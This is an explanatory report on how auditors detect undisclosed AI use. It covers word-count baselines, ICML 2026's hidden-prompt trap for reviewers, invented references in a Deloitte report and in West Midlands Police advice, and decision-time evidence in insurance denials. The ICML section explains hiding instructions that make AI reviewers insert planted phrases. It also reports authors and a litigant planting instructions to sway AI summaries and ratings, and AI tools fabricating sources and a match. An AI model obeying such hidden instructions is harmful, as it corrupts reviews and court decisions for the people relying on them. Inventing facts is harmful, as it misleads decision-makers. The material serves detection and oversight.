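n = [1.645 × (0.500 + 0.497) / 0.05]² ≈ 1,080

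So with about 1,100 letters, the office has a 95% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The method is poor at finding rare use, since the office needs about 4,300 letters at 5% adoption and about 108,000 at 1%.

These figures assume that the office knows the 50% exactly. In practice it has to estimate that percentage from old letters, and a line fitted to 2018–2022 becomes less certain the further the office extends it. The next table shows how many letters the office needs from each of the six years (the five baseline years and the year it is testing) to detect 10% adoption with the same error rates.

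| Year tested | Letters needed from each year |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 2,300 |
| 2026 | about 5,200 |
| 2030 | about 12,100 |

Even these numbers are based on a perfectly straight trend. Real word use also fluctuates from year to year, and adding more letters does not remove that uncertainty. If the standard error of the expected value is above about 1.5 percentage points, no number of new letters can give 95% power to detect 10% adoption.

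The office could instead assume no trend and average the old years. It would then need only about 1,300 letters from each year, however old the baseline. But if the share had been rising by one point a year since 2018, the share in the 2026 letters would be six points above the average, and the office would appear to have 12% AI adoption even if nobody there used AI.

### What else could change the words

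Any other five-point rise looks the same as 10% adoption, and ordinary events can easily cause one:

- **A new template.** If the office introduces a standard paragraph that contains a marker word and uses it in 10% of letters, the share rises from 50% to 55%.
- **Different staff.** Suppose one team's letters contain a marker word 40% of the time and another's 60%. If the second team goes from writing half the letters to writing three-quarters, the share again rises to 55%.
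- **Longer letters.** If the words are spread evenly through the text, letters that are 15% longer have the same effect.

Template text can distort comparisons of word use. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that biomedical papers seemed to grow much more alike after 2022. Most of the change came from standard passages about licences, open data and authors' roles, and it largely disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases. Kobak and colleagues had to delete text such as copyright lines from 286,744 abstracts before they could count words. The office should likewise remove template text from its documents, and it should compare extracts of equal length.

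To account for staff changes, the office can calculate a separate expectation for each team or compare each caseworker's letters with their own older ones. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), an older British version of the auditing standard, notes that analytical procedures may work better on individual parts of an organisation than on the whole. The office can also track control words that AI is not expected to overuse. Gray used "red", "blue" and "yellow", and found that the number of papers containing them exceeded the expected number by an amount equal to only 0.6% of all papers.

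Changes in how people write without AI are harder to rule out. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction and found that the prose had started to become denser before ChatGPT was released. People may also pick up AI vocabulary from what they read. *Lexical Diffusion* (Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi, 2026) examined 605 articles whose authors disclosed no AI writing help, all from one eye-research journal. AI-associated words became more common each year in these articles, while control words did not. These writers may have been copying AI style or using AI without disclosing it, and word counts cannot distinguish the two.

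Human authors copying AI vocabulary could account for a good deal of the biomedical estimate, but probably not all of it. With one fixed set of 251 marker words, the share of papers containing at least one rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 68% for this set implies that they expected a share of about 84% without AI use. If copying had raised the share among human-written papers to 90%, the estimate would still be 50%. The true figure could be zero only if the share among human-written papers had risen by 12 points in three years, when its earlier trend pointed to a rise of about one.

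Some authors remove words that readers associate with AI. Gray reports that several well-known marker words became less common soon after researchers publicised them in March and April 2024. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, but only 71 words followed this pattern, while 796 still showed a clear rise. A broad set of ordinary words will therefore stay useful for detection longer than a short list of famous ones. Even so, if caseworkers edit their AI-assisted letters until only 75% contain a marker word, 10% adoption raises the overall share of letters with a marker word by 2.5 points, and the office needs 4,300 letters instead of 1,100 to detect AI use.

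Gray also suggests looking at words that AI underuses, since it is easier for an author to delete "crucial" than to put back a plain word that the AI left out. Bekkerman and colleagues found 199 words in decline, including "good" and "happen".

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) concludes that for most AI-associated words it is unsafe to infer AI use from a single appearance, and that some of these words may become part of normal academic writing.

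Holzwarth and colleagues accept that their straight-line trend becomes less believable each year. By 2030, it would be based on letters by people who had never used a chatbot, while many of the office's staff will have learned to write with one. The office can keep its baseline usable for longer by saving its old letters and having some staff write new ones under supervision without AI. If it has no usable baseline, it can still measure growth from today, as monthly monitoring does.

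### How few authors disclose AI use

Authors disclose far less AI use than any of these methods detect:

| Source | Papers | Share that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers from 2023 on | 0.1% |
| Gray | about 2.6 million articles from 2024 | 0.06% |
| Inooka and colleagues | 633 eye-research articles, January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |

A fourth count, *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 articles, or 2.5%. Disclosure is becoming more common. In the papers He and Bu studied, it reached 0.43% in early 2025, and in the eye-research journal it rose from 2.3% of articles in 2024 to 7.6% in the first months of 2026.

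He and Bu calculated that there were about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for each paper that disclosed it. That ratio implies that about 17% of papers used AI. If the true figure was closer to the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues found for 2025, there were about 180 AI-assisted papers for each disclosure, although the two studies cover different papers.

Not all of these papers broke a rule. About 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had an AI policy, which nearly always required disclosure, but many journals exempt copy-editing or grammar checks. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) points out that the criteria for disclosure are unclear and that authors may fear a lower score if they admit to using AI. Word counts cannot distinguish exempt polishing from AI-written arguments, so they cannot show how many papers broke a rule.

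AI text grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. This is only moderate evidence that the policies failed, because He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers often take months to appear. Gray proposes requiring every author to declare whether they used AI. A missing declaration would then stand out, and an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie instead of staying silent. The benefits office could easily add such a field to its decision form.

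### What detection is worth when most texts involve AI

If AI has helped with 89% of documents, an auditor learns very little from finding that it helped with a particular one. The estimate for the whole body of text is still useful for checking an organisation's claims about its AI use. If caseworkers declare AI use in 5% of letters and the word counts indicate 50%, the declarations are probably incomplete, and the auditor can report this without accusing anyone.

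For a single decision, what the AI did matters more. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, distinguishes routine help, such as formatting and language editing, from help that shapes a judgement, such as choosing a method or interpreting data. Mirończuk argues that an author must be able to understand, justify and defend each claim that AI has shaped, and that a disclosure statement does not show that the author can.

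An auditor can test directly whether caseworkers are able to explain their decisions. The benefits office could draw 59 recent decisions at random and ask the caseworker responsible for each to explain, from the evidence in the file, why they allowed or refused the claim. If they can explain all 59, discovery sampling gives 95% confidence that caseworkers could explain more than 95% of decisions. A caseworker could still accept a chatbot's recommendation and work out the reasons afterwards, so the office should ask soon after the decision and without warning.

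## The ICML 2026 conference: hidden phrases as a test of individual reviews

Word counts and text detectors rely on traces that AI leaves by accident. In early 2026, the organisers of ICML, the machine learning conference that ran the experiment on AI policies, created a deliberate trace by hiding instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The instructions told any AI system that read the file to use two particular phrases in its review. The test flagged 795 reviews by people who were not allowed to use AI, and the organisers estimated the chance of flagging even one review by coincidence at 1 in 10,000. However, the test missed most of the AI use that reviewers later admitted.

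### What the organisers did

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and its results. ICML had two policies for reviewers. One banned AI at every stage, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand a paper and polish their own text. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and the organisers say they applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or said either policy was fine.

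The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They put the instruction where AI software would read it but a person looking at the page would not. They then searched each review for its paper's two phrases. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

ICML deleted the 795 flagged reviews, which came from 506 reviewers. It removed 51 of them from the reviewer pool because the test had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were serving under a rule that requires a paper's authors to nominate one of themselves to review other papers. ICML rejected the 497 papers whose authors had nominated them, about 2% of all submissions.

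The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. Kim and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, report about 53,000 reviews under the ban, so the test flagged 1.5% of them. The flagged reviews came from between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban.

The same test flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML didn't penalise those reviewers because the policy allowed them to give papers to an AI system and have it polish their reviews, and either use could have introduced the phrases. The lower rate under the ban suggests the ban had some effect, but many reviewers had chosen their policy, so the two groups probably differed anyway.

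### Why the test does not depend on how people write

A text detector's false positive rate varies between writers and can change over time. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, the paper behind ICML's test, by having the organisers choose the phrases at random. A reviewer who has not seen the hidden instruction cannot know which pair of phrases the organisers drew, so their review can match that pair only by chance, whatever their writing style.

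The chance of such a match is easy to calculate. The number of possible pairs in the dictionary is:

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.45 billion

Suppose a human-written review happens to contain 10 dictionary phrases. These form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the chance that one of them is the planted pair is 45 in 14.45 billion, or about 1 in 321 million. If all 53,000 reviews were like this, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be no more than:

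53,000 × 45 / 14.45 billion ≈ 0.00017

That is about 1 in 6,000. Adding the chances gives an upper limit even if the reviews are not independent, which matters because reviewers of the same paper share the same planted pair.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of wrongly flagging even one item among all those tested. The organisers reported a rate of 0.0001. This corresponds to an average of about 27 pairs, or roughly eight dictionary phrases, per review, so the reported figure is plausible.

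The second phrase greatly reduces false flags. With only one planted phrase, a review containing 10 dictionary phrases would match by chance 10 times in 170,000, so the organisers could have expected about three false flags among 53,000 human-written reviews. Even a text detector as good as Pangram, which wrongly flagged one in 5,000 scientific abstracts, would produce about ten.

Choosing the phrases at random also protects reviewers with an unusual style from false matches. A reviewer whose text contains 40 dictionary phrases still has only about a 1 in 19 million chance of a false match, and the next paper has a different pair of phrases.

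The guarantee on the error rate covers only reviewers who use the hidden phrases by coincidence. A reviewer might also copy a sentence containing the phrases from another reviewer's AI-written report on the same paper. An organisation should therefore ask the person for an explanation before imposing a penalty, however small the calculated error rate.

The phrases also have to be random. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) gives "The claims of the paper" as one of the phrases, and quotes a reviewer who found the same instruction in all four of her papers. The organisers declined to discuss the details. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, its error rate would again depend on how often people write those phrases themselves.

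### Why the usual corrections can make the test useless

An auditor who runs thousands of tests normally makes each one stricter to limit false alarms. The best-known method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of at least one false alarm (the family-wise error rate) equally among the tests. With a limit of 5% and 10,000 reviews, the test on each review can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of a false alarm.

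Rao and colleagues planted invented citations, each combining a surname with a year and chosen from 109,989 possibilities. If a human-written review contains one of these citations, the chance that it is the planted one is 1 in 109,989. That is more than the 1 in 200,000 allowed, so under the Bonferroni correction the auditor could not flag any review, even one that contains the planted citation. The Holm correction is usually more powerful, but it fails too because it applies the same limit to the strongest piece of evidence before relaxing the limit for the rest.

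Both corrections waste most of the 5% allowance on reviews that cannot produce a false match. Rao and colleagues found an average of 0.032 possible citations per review in 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, or about 320 in total. The chance of one or more false matches was therefore at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%, so an auditor could flag every match and stay well below the 5% limit.

If the total is too high, their method sets aside some of the reviews that contain many candidate phrases, or some of the phrases that appear in many reviews. Neither choice uses the list of which phrase went into which paper. Otherwise, an auditor could keep the convenient matches and discard the rest, and the error guarantee would no longer hold.

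Rao and colleagues added 100 AI reviews with planted phrases to the ICLR 2021 reviews and tested three kinds of phrase:

| Planted phrase | Possible phrases | AI reviews that included it | Survived paraphrasing by another AI | Caught with a family-wise error limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 100% |
| Set opening words | 1,200 | 80% to 96% | 0% | 6% |
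| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 45% to 95% | 81% to 95% | 0% |

The ranges in the third column cover different AI models with the best-performing general hiding method. The last column counts only AI reviews that included the phrase. The method flagged none of the 10,022 original reviews.

Technical terms failed because human reviewers use them too. The average review contained 4.6 of the 1,000 terms, so flagging every match would have produced about 46 false flags. To get below the 1% limit, the method had to exclude so many reviews and terms that it detected nothing.

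ICML largely avoided this problem by using pairs of phrases. With 14.45 billion possible pairs and a 5% limit, an auditor could flag a review containing up to 165 dictionary phrases even with the Bonferroni correction. An organisation that can use a large enough set of phrases therefore doesn't need the more complicated method.

### How often AI systems follow the instruction

In experiments by Rao and colleagues, the best combination of phrase and hiding method worked in 98.6% of AI reviews. But performance depended heavily on the combination, and one hiding method worked every time with some models and almost never with another.

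Those experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The ICML organisers ran their own tests shortly before the January 2026 submission deadline and reported success rates of over 80% for most models. An auditor should repeat such a test with current models before relying on hidden phrases, because some models now flag hidden instructions to the user. Techdirt's *prompt injection* describes informal tests by lawyers in which only some models quickly pointed out the hidden text.

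The method can work on other kinds of document. When Rao and colleagues planted citations in 52 research grant proposals, GPT-4o included them in 89% of its reviews.

People can also defeat the test without knowing about it, by rewriting the AI's text, deleting an odd phrase, or giving the AI only part of the document. Converting the file to another format can remove the hidden instruction or make it visible. The test works best against someone who uploads the whole file and pastes the answer into the review with few changes.

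### Why 1.5% is a minimum

Because false matches are so unlikely, the correction from the parliamentary case simplifies to prevalence equals flag rate divided by sensitivity. If the test caught 80% of reviews with pasted AI text, about 1.9% of reviews under the ban contained such text. If half of the reviewers who pasted AI text removed the phrases, sensitivity falls to 40% and the estimate rises to about 3.8%.

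The pattern of flags suggests that the test's sensitivity was well below 80%, or that most flagged reviewers used AI for only some of their reviews. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each. At 80% sensitivity, a reviewer who pasted AI text into all five would have at least three flagged about 94% of the time. But only 51 of the 506 flagged reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged.

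Other evidence, including the Pangram results described earlier, points to far more AI use. After the conference, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey that excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. Of 732 respondents under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using AI. If that share holds for all the reviewers the test did not flag, about 2,400 more people broke the rule, and the test caught about 17% of the rule-breakers.

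The 17% is a rough figure because only about 7% of all reviewers answered the survey, and some who used AI may have denied it even anonymously. It is also different from the test's sensitivity for pasted reviews, which nobody has measured. Across both policies, reviewers most often reported using AI to polish their own text and understand the paper, and many such uses would leave no planted phrase in the review. Someone who rewrites an AI's verdict in their own words will usually pass the test too.

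Publicity further reduces the test's power to detect AI use. The organisers said the method was easy to get around, particularly once people knew about it, and that it had been public for almost the whole review period. Some survey respondents called it "already obsolete". If ICML repeats the test and flags fewer reviews, the organisers won't know whether reviewers have stopped using AI or have learned to remove the phrases. The Victorian department's blocks on ChatGPT created the same ambiguity in its web logs.

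Even so, a test with low sensitivity can disprove a claim that nobody uses AI. If contractors paste AI text into 20 reports and the test has only a 17% chance of catching each one, it still has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one.

### Objections to the test and the penalty

Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. He also said that he initially rejected a paper because he found a hidden instruction in it and assumed that its authors had planted it. He changed his mind only after finding another instruction in a second paper.

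His suspicion was reasonable, because authors have planted instructions to get better reviews. In a test by Rao and colleagues, an instruction asking for a high rating raised the average AI rating from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), ICLR now classifies hidden instructions to AI in papers as research misconduct. A conference that plants its own instructions therefore needs to tell reviewers who notice them not to blame the authors, as NeurIPS says it did.

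Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-author of the paper behind the test, told The Transmitter that researchers had given the approach "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI. The organisers also argued that reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, and that a conference must act on broken promises if people are to trust each other. This reply is fairly strong, since nobody was forced to write a review with AI. It is weaker for the 486 reviewers who, according to Kim and colleagues, joined during the review period and had to follow the ban.

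ICML had also given some warning. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) announced in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that the conference would use automated tools to help detect AI use, but they did not say that the papers would contain a test.

The penalty is harder to defend. When ICML rejected a paper because of its nominated reviewer, it also penalised the co-authors, even if they had followed every rule. In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), the machine learning researcher Ben Recht called the test a "sting operation" and the response a farce, arguing that an overloaded review system pushes people towards AI. He also wrote that ICML had rejected every paper by a flagged reviewer, but according to the organisers, it rejected only those for which that person was the nominated reviewer. ICML had warned in its *Peer-review Ethics*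 that it might go further and reject all of a reviewer's own papers for breaking the AI policy.

ICML banned AI at any stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The rule was clear, but the penalty was the same whether a reviewer pasted in one AI-written paragraph or had AI write the whole review. The organisers said that a flag showed only that the reviewer had used AI at some point, and that they were not judging the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

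Some reviewers may also have forgotten which policy applied to them. In the survey, 9.7% said they were unsure. However, the survey took place more than two months after the reviews, and the reviewing website had shown a reminder on every paper. An employer could avoid this dispute by asking people to confirm the rule each time they submit a document.

### Where an organisation could plant such a test

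Whether a planted test is lawful depends on the country, the contract and the document, so an organisation should take legal advice first. A test is probably safest in a file that the organisation writes itself and sends to a contractor who has agreed in writing not to use AI. The contract should define AI use, say that files may contain hidden tests, and state the penalty. It doesn't need to reveal the phrases or how the organisation hides them. ICML's test still caught 506 people after its method became public, so giving notice does not make a test useless.

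If the benefits office pays outside doctors to assess claimants from a written case summary, it could plant phrases in the summaries and search the doctors' reports for them. It should not alter the claimants' own medical letters, because those are evidence. If 100 reports each contain 10 dictionary phrases by chance, one planted phrase gives a family-wise error rate of at most 0.6%, and two give about 1 in 3 million. A small office might accept one phrase for a first inquiry, but it should use two if a doctor could lose work as a result.

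The planted phrase must also be harmless if nobody notices it. An invented citation in a medical report could mislead the official who reads it, so the office should use an ordinary phrase that doesn't change the meaning, or run the test only on invented cases mixed in with the real ones. The office should keep a clean copy of every real file, because another person may later use AI on it with permission. A screen reader might also read the hidden instruction aloud to a blind contractor, so the office should offer blind contractors an unmarked file.

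Testing employees in secret is riskier, since privacy and employment laws in many countries restrict covert monitoring. Hiding instructions in documents for people who have not consented to a test, such as judges or opposing lawyers, is worse still. An instruction that changes an AI summary of a court filing could affect the case. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden instructions to AI in court filings and hid more after being caught.

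## Consultancy reports and a police decision: AI use found through false statements

ICML had to plant its phrases before anyone wrote a review. An auditor who starts after the documents are written can look for false statements instead, because AI models sometimes cite books that do not exist or describe events that never happened. In 2025, false statements exposed undisclosed AI use in a Deloitte report for the Australian government and in police advice about a football match in Birmingham. In both cases, the organisation's own checks missed the errors, and an outsider who knew the subject noticed them.

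### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or break other conditions. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist asked the department about references that seemed to be invented. A welfare academic had alerted the journalist. Fortune (2025) named Chris Rudge as the researcher who spotted the errors.

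Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include the journalist's list. Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. A 2012 article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real, but Deloitte gave it the wrong title. Deloitte also used it to support a point about software design, although it was about conditions on welfare payments.

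In a letter to Australia's finance department on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said that just before issuing the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they gave the AI their source list, the draft citations and a style guide. If this account is right, the invented books came from work the staff probably saw as tidying up, and AI had no influence on the recommendations. The false references can't confirm this, since they would look the same if AI had also drafted the paragraphs around them.

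The routine control here was a human review of the AI's output. Deloitte said in its letter that staff had reviewed the output in line with company policy, correcting some errors and missing others. This is hard to reconcile with its apology on 14 October, in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The employment department also accepted the report without noticing the errors.

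Deloitte had disclosed some of its AI use from the start. The department had agreed that Deloitte could analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool, but did not know that it had also used AI on the citations. The corrected version of 26 September removed the invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge, and disclosed the use of AI. However, when Deloitte's covering letter describes that disclosure, it mentions only the agreed code tool, so someone relying on the letter would not learn that other AI tools had caused the errors.

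The department demanded that Deloitte refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed. It said the report fell below professional standards and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

### The football match that never happened

Maccabi Tel Aviv were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which the council convenes to advise on safety at sports grounds, decided on police advice to bar the visiting fans. After heavy public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report and reconsidered the ban on 24 October. The police report said that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs have never played each other.

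Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, told MPs about the error on 1 December, according to the hearing transcript, *Football Policing* (Home Affairs Committee, 2025). West Ham had played a Greek club on the day of the supposed Maccabi match. Maccabi's last actual match in the UK was against Chelsea, and Mann had attended it. He said he would have expected the police to ask their London colleagues how the fans had behaved at West Ham, which would have exposed the mistake at once.

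Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted to the MPs that the match was fictitious but blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had done an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from Google. Six days later he wrote to correct this. In a further letter, Guildford (2026) explained that on 5 September the force's intelligence manager had asked Microsoft Copilot about Maccabi's last UK match and emailed the result to a commander. The false match then went into an operational plan, a briefing to senior officers and the written report. It went uncorrected for almost three months until Mann's evidence, and the force took another six weeks to admit the cause.

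In a letter titled *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026) found that some material in the written report had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, which might have caught the error. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

Guildford's denials also show the weakness of asking an organisation's leaders whether staff used AI. Nobody had told him about Copilot, so the MPs concluded that he had not misled them intentionally, although they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". The inspectors learned of the Copilot search from another interviewee. An auditor should therefore ask whoever did the research.

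### How much the AI errors mattered to the ban

The invented match probably had little effect on the original decision. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that the match first reached the advisory group in the report for its later meeting. He listed eight inaccuracies in that report and attributed only the match to AI.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes a larger role for AI. The police had based their advice mainly on disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and confidential evidence indicated that some of their key claims about it had also come from Copilot. The police included some of the AI-derived information in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The committee also learned that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. It did not list the claims that came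 from AI, so outsiders cannot judge how much the decision depended on them.

Both inquiries described the underlying problem as confirmation bias, meaning that the police too readily accepted evidence that the fans were dangerous. People can make this mistake without AI. The report put the number of officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, for example, but the Dutch police told the inspectors that it was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption".

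The police watchdog announced in August that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The staff member is alleged to have taken false information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation is still open, and the watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone should face a disciplinary hearing.

### Checking references and claims as an audit test

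Both discoveries depended on a reader who happened to know the subject. An auditor can test documents on any subject by listing their references and checkable claims, such as dates, quotations, court cases and past events, and looking up a random sample.

For each reference, the auditor should find the source, compare its title and author with the citation, and read enough to see whether it supports the statement. The last step matters because checking only that a similar article by Carney existed would have missed Deloitte's misuse of it. If the source cannot be found, the auditor can ask the document's author for a copy and contact the person named as the source's author. That person is often easy to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that when invented references name real researchers, those researchers have published 69% more than researchers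 cited in comparable real references.

The benefits office's decisions cite medical reports and sections of the benefit rules, so the auditor could start with the simpler step of quickly checking whether each report is in the file and each rule exists.

Checking a few claims is more likely to show that a document is unreliable than to find a particular error. Suppose the police report contained 80 checkable claims, including the eight that Cooke found to be wrong. Ten claims drawn at random would include at least one of the eight about 67% of the time, but would include the claim about the West Ham match only 12.5% of the time. For a decision this serious, the auditor should check every claim it depends on.

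### The chance that a document contains a false reference

Let h be the probability that a reference supplied by AI is false, after any checking by the document's author. If the errors are independent, they add up as false flags did in the Victorian cases, and a document with m AI-supplied references contains at least one false one with probability:

1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

Published values of h vary widely. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of AI-generated references were false. Rates are lower for AI systems that search the web. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten such systems and found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own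 links, only 0.4% to 1.8% of the links in the final answers were probably invented. These figures are for links, so the rates may differ for references to books, and the models tested are now old.

The table uses values from across this range. The last column shows how many documents an auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding a false reference, if 10% of documents contain ten AI-supplied references each and the rest contain no false ones.

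| Share of AI-supplied references that are false (h) | Chance of at least one false reference among 10 | Chance among 40 | Documents to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 33 |
| 13% | 75% | 99.6% | 39 |
| 3% | 26% | 70% | 113 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 612 |

When h is 20%, the test needs only slightly more documents to find AI use than the 29 a perfect reader would need. When h is 0.5%, it needs about 20 times as many. Authors who check their own references lower h, as a better model would. If they remove four in five of the false references, an h of 3% falls to about 0.6%.

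The sample sizes assume that the auditor checks every reference in each document. If one reference in 40 is false, checking ten of them will find it only a quarter of the time. False references may also cluster in a few documents, which would make the table too optimistic. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, with seven in one paper.

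### How common invented references are

Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT, usually because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since then as invented, the same reasoning as in the biomedical word counts. By August 2025, the invented share ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) to 1.91% at SSRN, an archive of social science and law papers. An auditor would need to check 156 random references from SSRN, or about 1,400 from the biology preprints, for a 95% chance of finding an invented one.

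Ordinary quality checks caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of those submitted to arXiv, another preprint archive, got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85% of the invented references remained.

Other counts are lower but have risen quickly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for peer-reviewed biomedical papers is 0.27% of references, or one invented reference for every seven papers, at about 51 references per paper. Most of this gap must come from the methods. Topaz and colleagues counted references they had identified as fabricated,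 and will have missed some, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which can include real references that are hard to find.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from the most recent conference. So far, the spread of AI use seems to have outweighed any improvement in the models, so checking for invented references has caught more papers. It could catch fewer if most AI tools start checking their own references.

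### Errors in the checking itself

Software can search for thousands of references in a day, but an auditor shouldn't report its results without checking them by hand. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about AI were invented. A later check against the papers' source files lowered the figure to about 0.14%. Nearly all the supposedly invented references came from mistakes in extracting and classifying them. In *Testing Our Foundations*, software and other checks flagged 464 references as suspicious, but only 30 remained after a cautious manual review.

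Manual checking is manageable because the auditor only needs to check the references that the software cannot find. It also brings the false positive rate close to zero for claims that a source does not exist, especially when the supposed author confirms that it doesn't.

### What a false reference proves

A false reference does not prove that AI was involved. People copy citations from other papers without reading them, mix up two articles or misremember a title, and a few invent sources deliberately. The auditor can estimate how often false references occur without AI by running the same test on documents from before November 2022. A wrong page number is an ordinary mistake, but a plausible, nonexistent book attributed to a real author is strong evidence of AI, particularly if the document contains several such references.

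The test also finds only careless use, so a report written entirely by AI will pass if the consultant checks every source. As h falls, a clean result becomes weaker evidence that nobody used AI. The auditor can partly compensate by checking more closely whether real sources support what the document says, since an AI system that never invents a source can still misuse one. This takes longer and requires more judgement, and people misuse sources too.

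The test's main advantage for the organisation is that a false statement matters whatever caused it. A text detector's flag is worthless if the author wrote the document unaided, and it can do serious harm, as the wrongly accused students found. An invented book, by contrast, is a defect in the report even if a consultant made it up. Before the police admitted where the West Ham match came from, Mann could already prove that it had never taken place. An auditor can likewise report the false statement first, have it corrected, and then ask the author how it got there.

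## Health insurance denials: what decision times and agreement rates show

A false reference can expose AI only if the decision includes some text. When an insurance company's doctor refuses to pay for a blood test, the record may contain little more than a code, a signature and a time. An auditor can still work out whether the doctor had time to read the file, and whether doctors' decisions agree with a computer's more often than before. Lawsuits against two American health insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, show how much this kind of evidence can prove. Neither case involves chatbots, and Cigna denies that its system is AI, but auditors could use the same tests on a caseworker who secretly follows a chatbot's advice.

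### Cigna's 300,000 refusals

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which Cigna uses to check bills for cheap tests and treatments. Software compares each procedure with a list of the diagnoses that justify it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, because many states require a doctor to review any refusal on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds.

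According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is two and a half working weeks for one doctor. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors did not review these patients' records.

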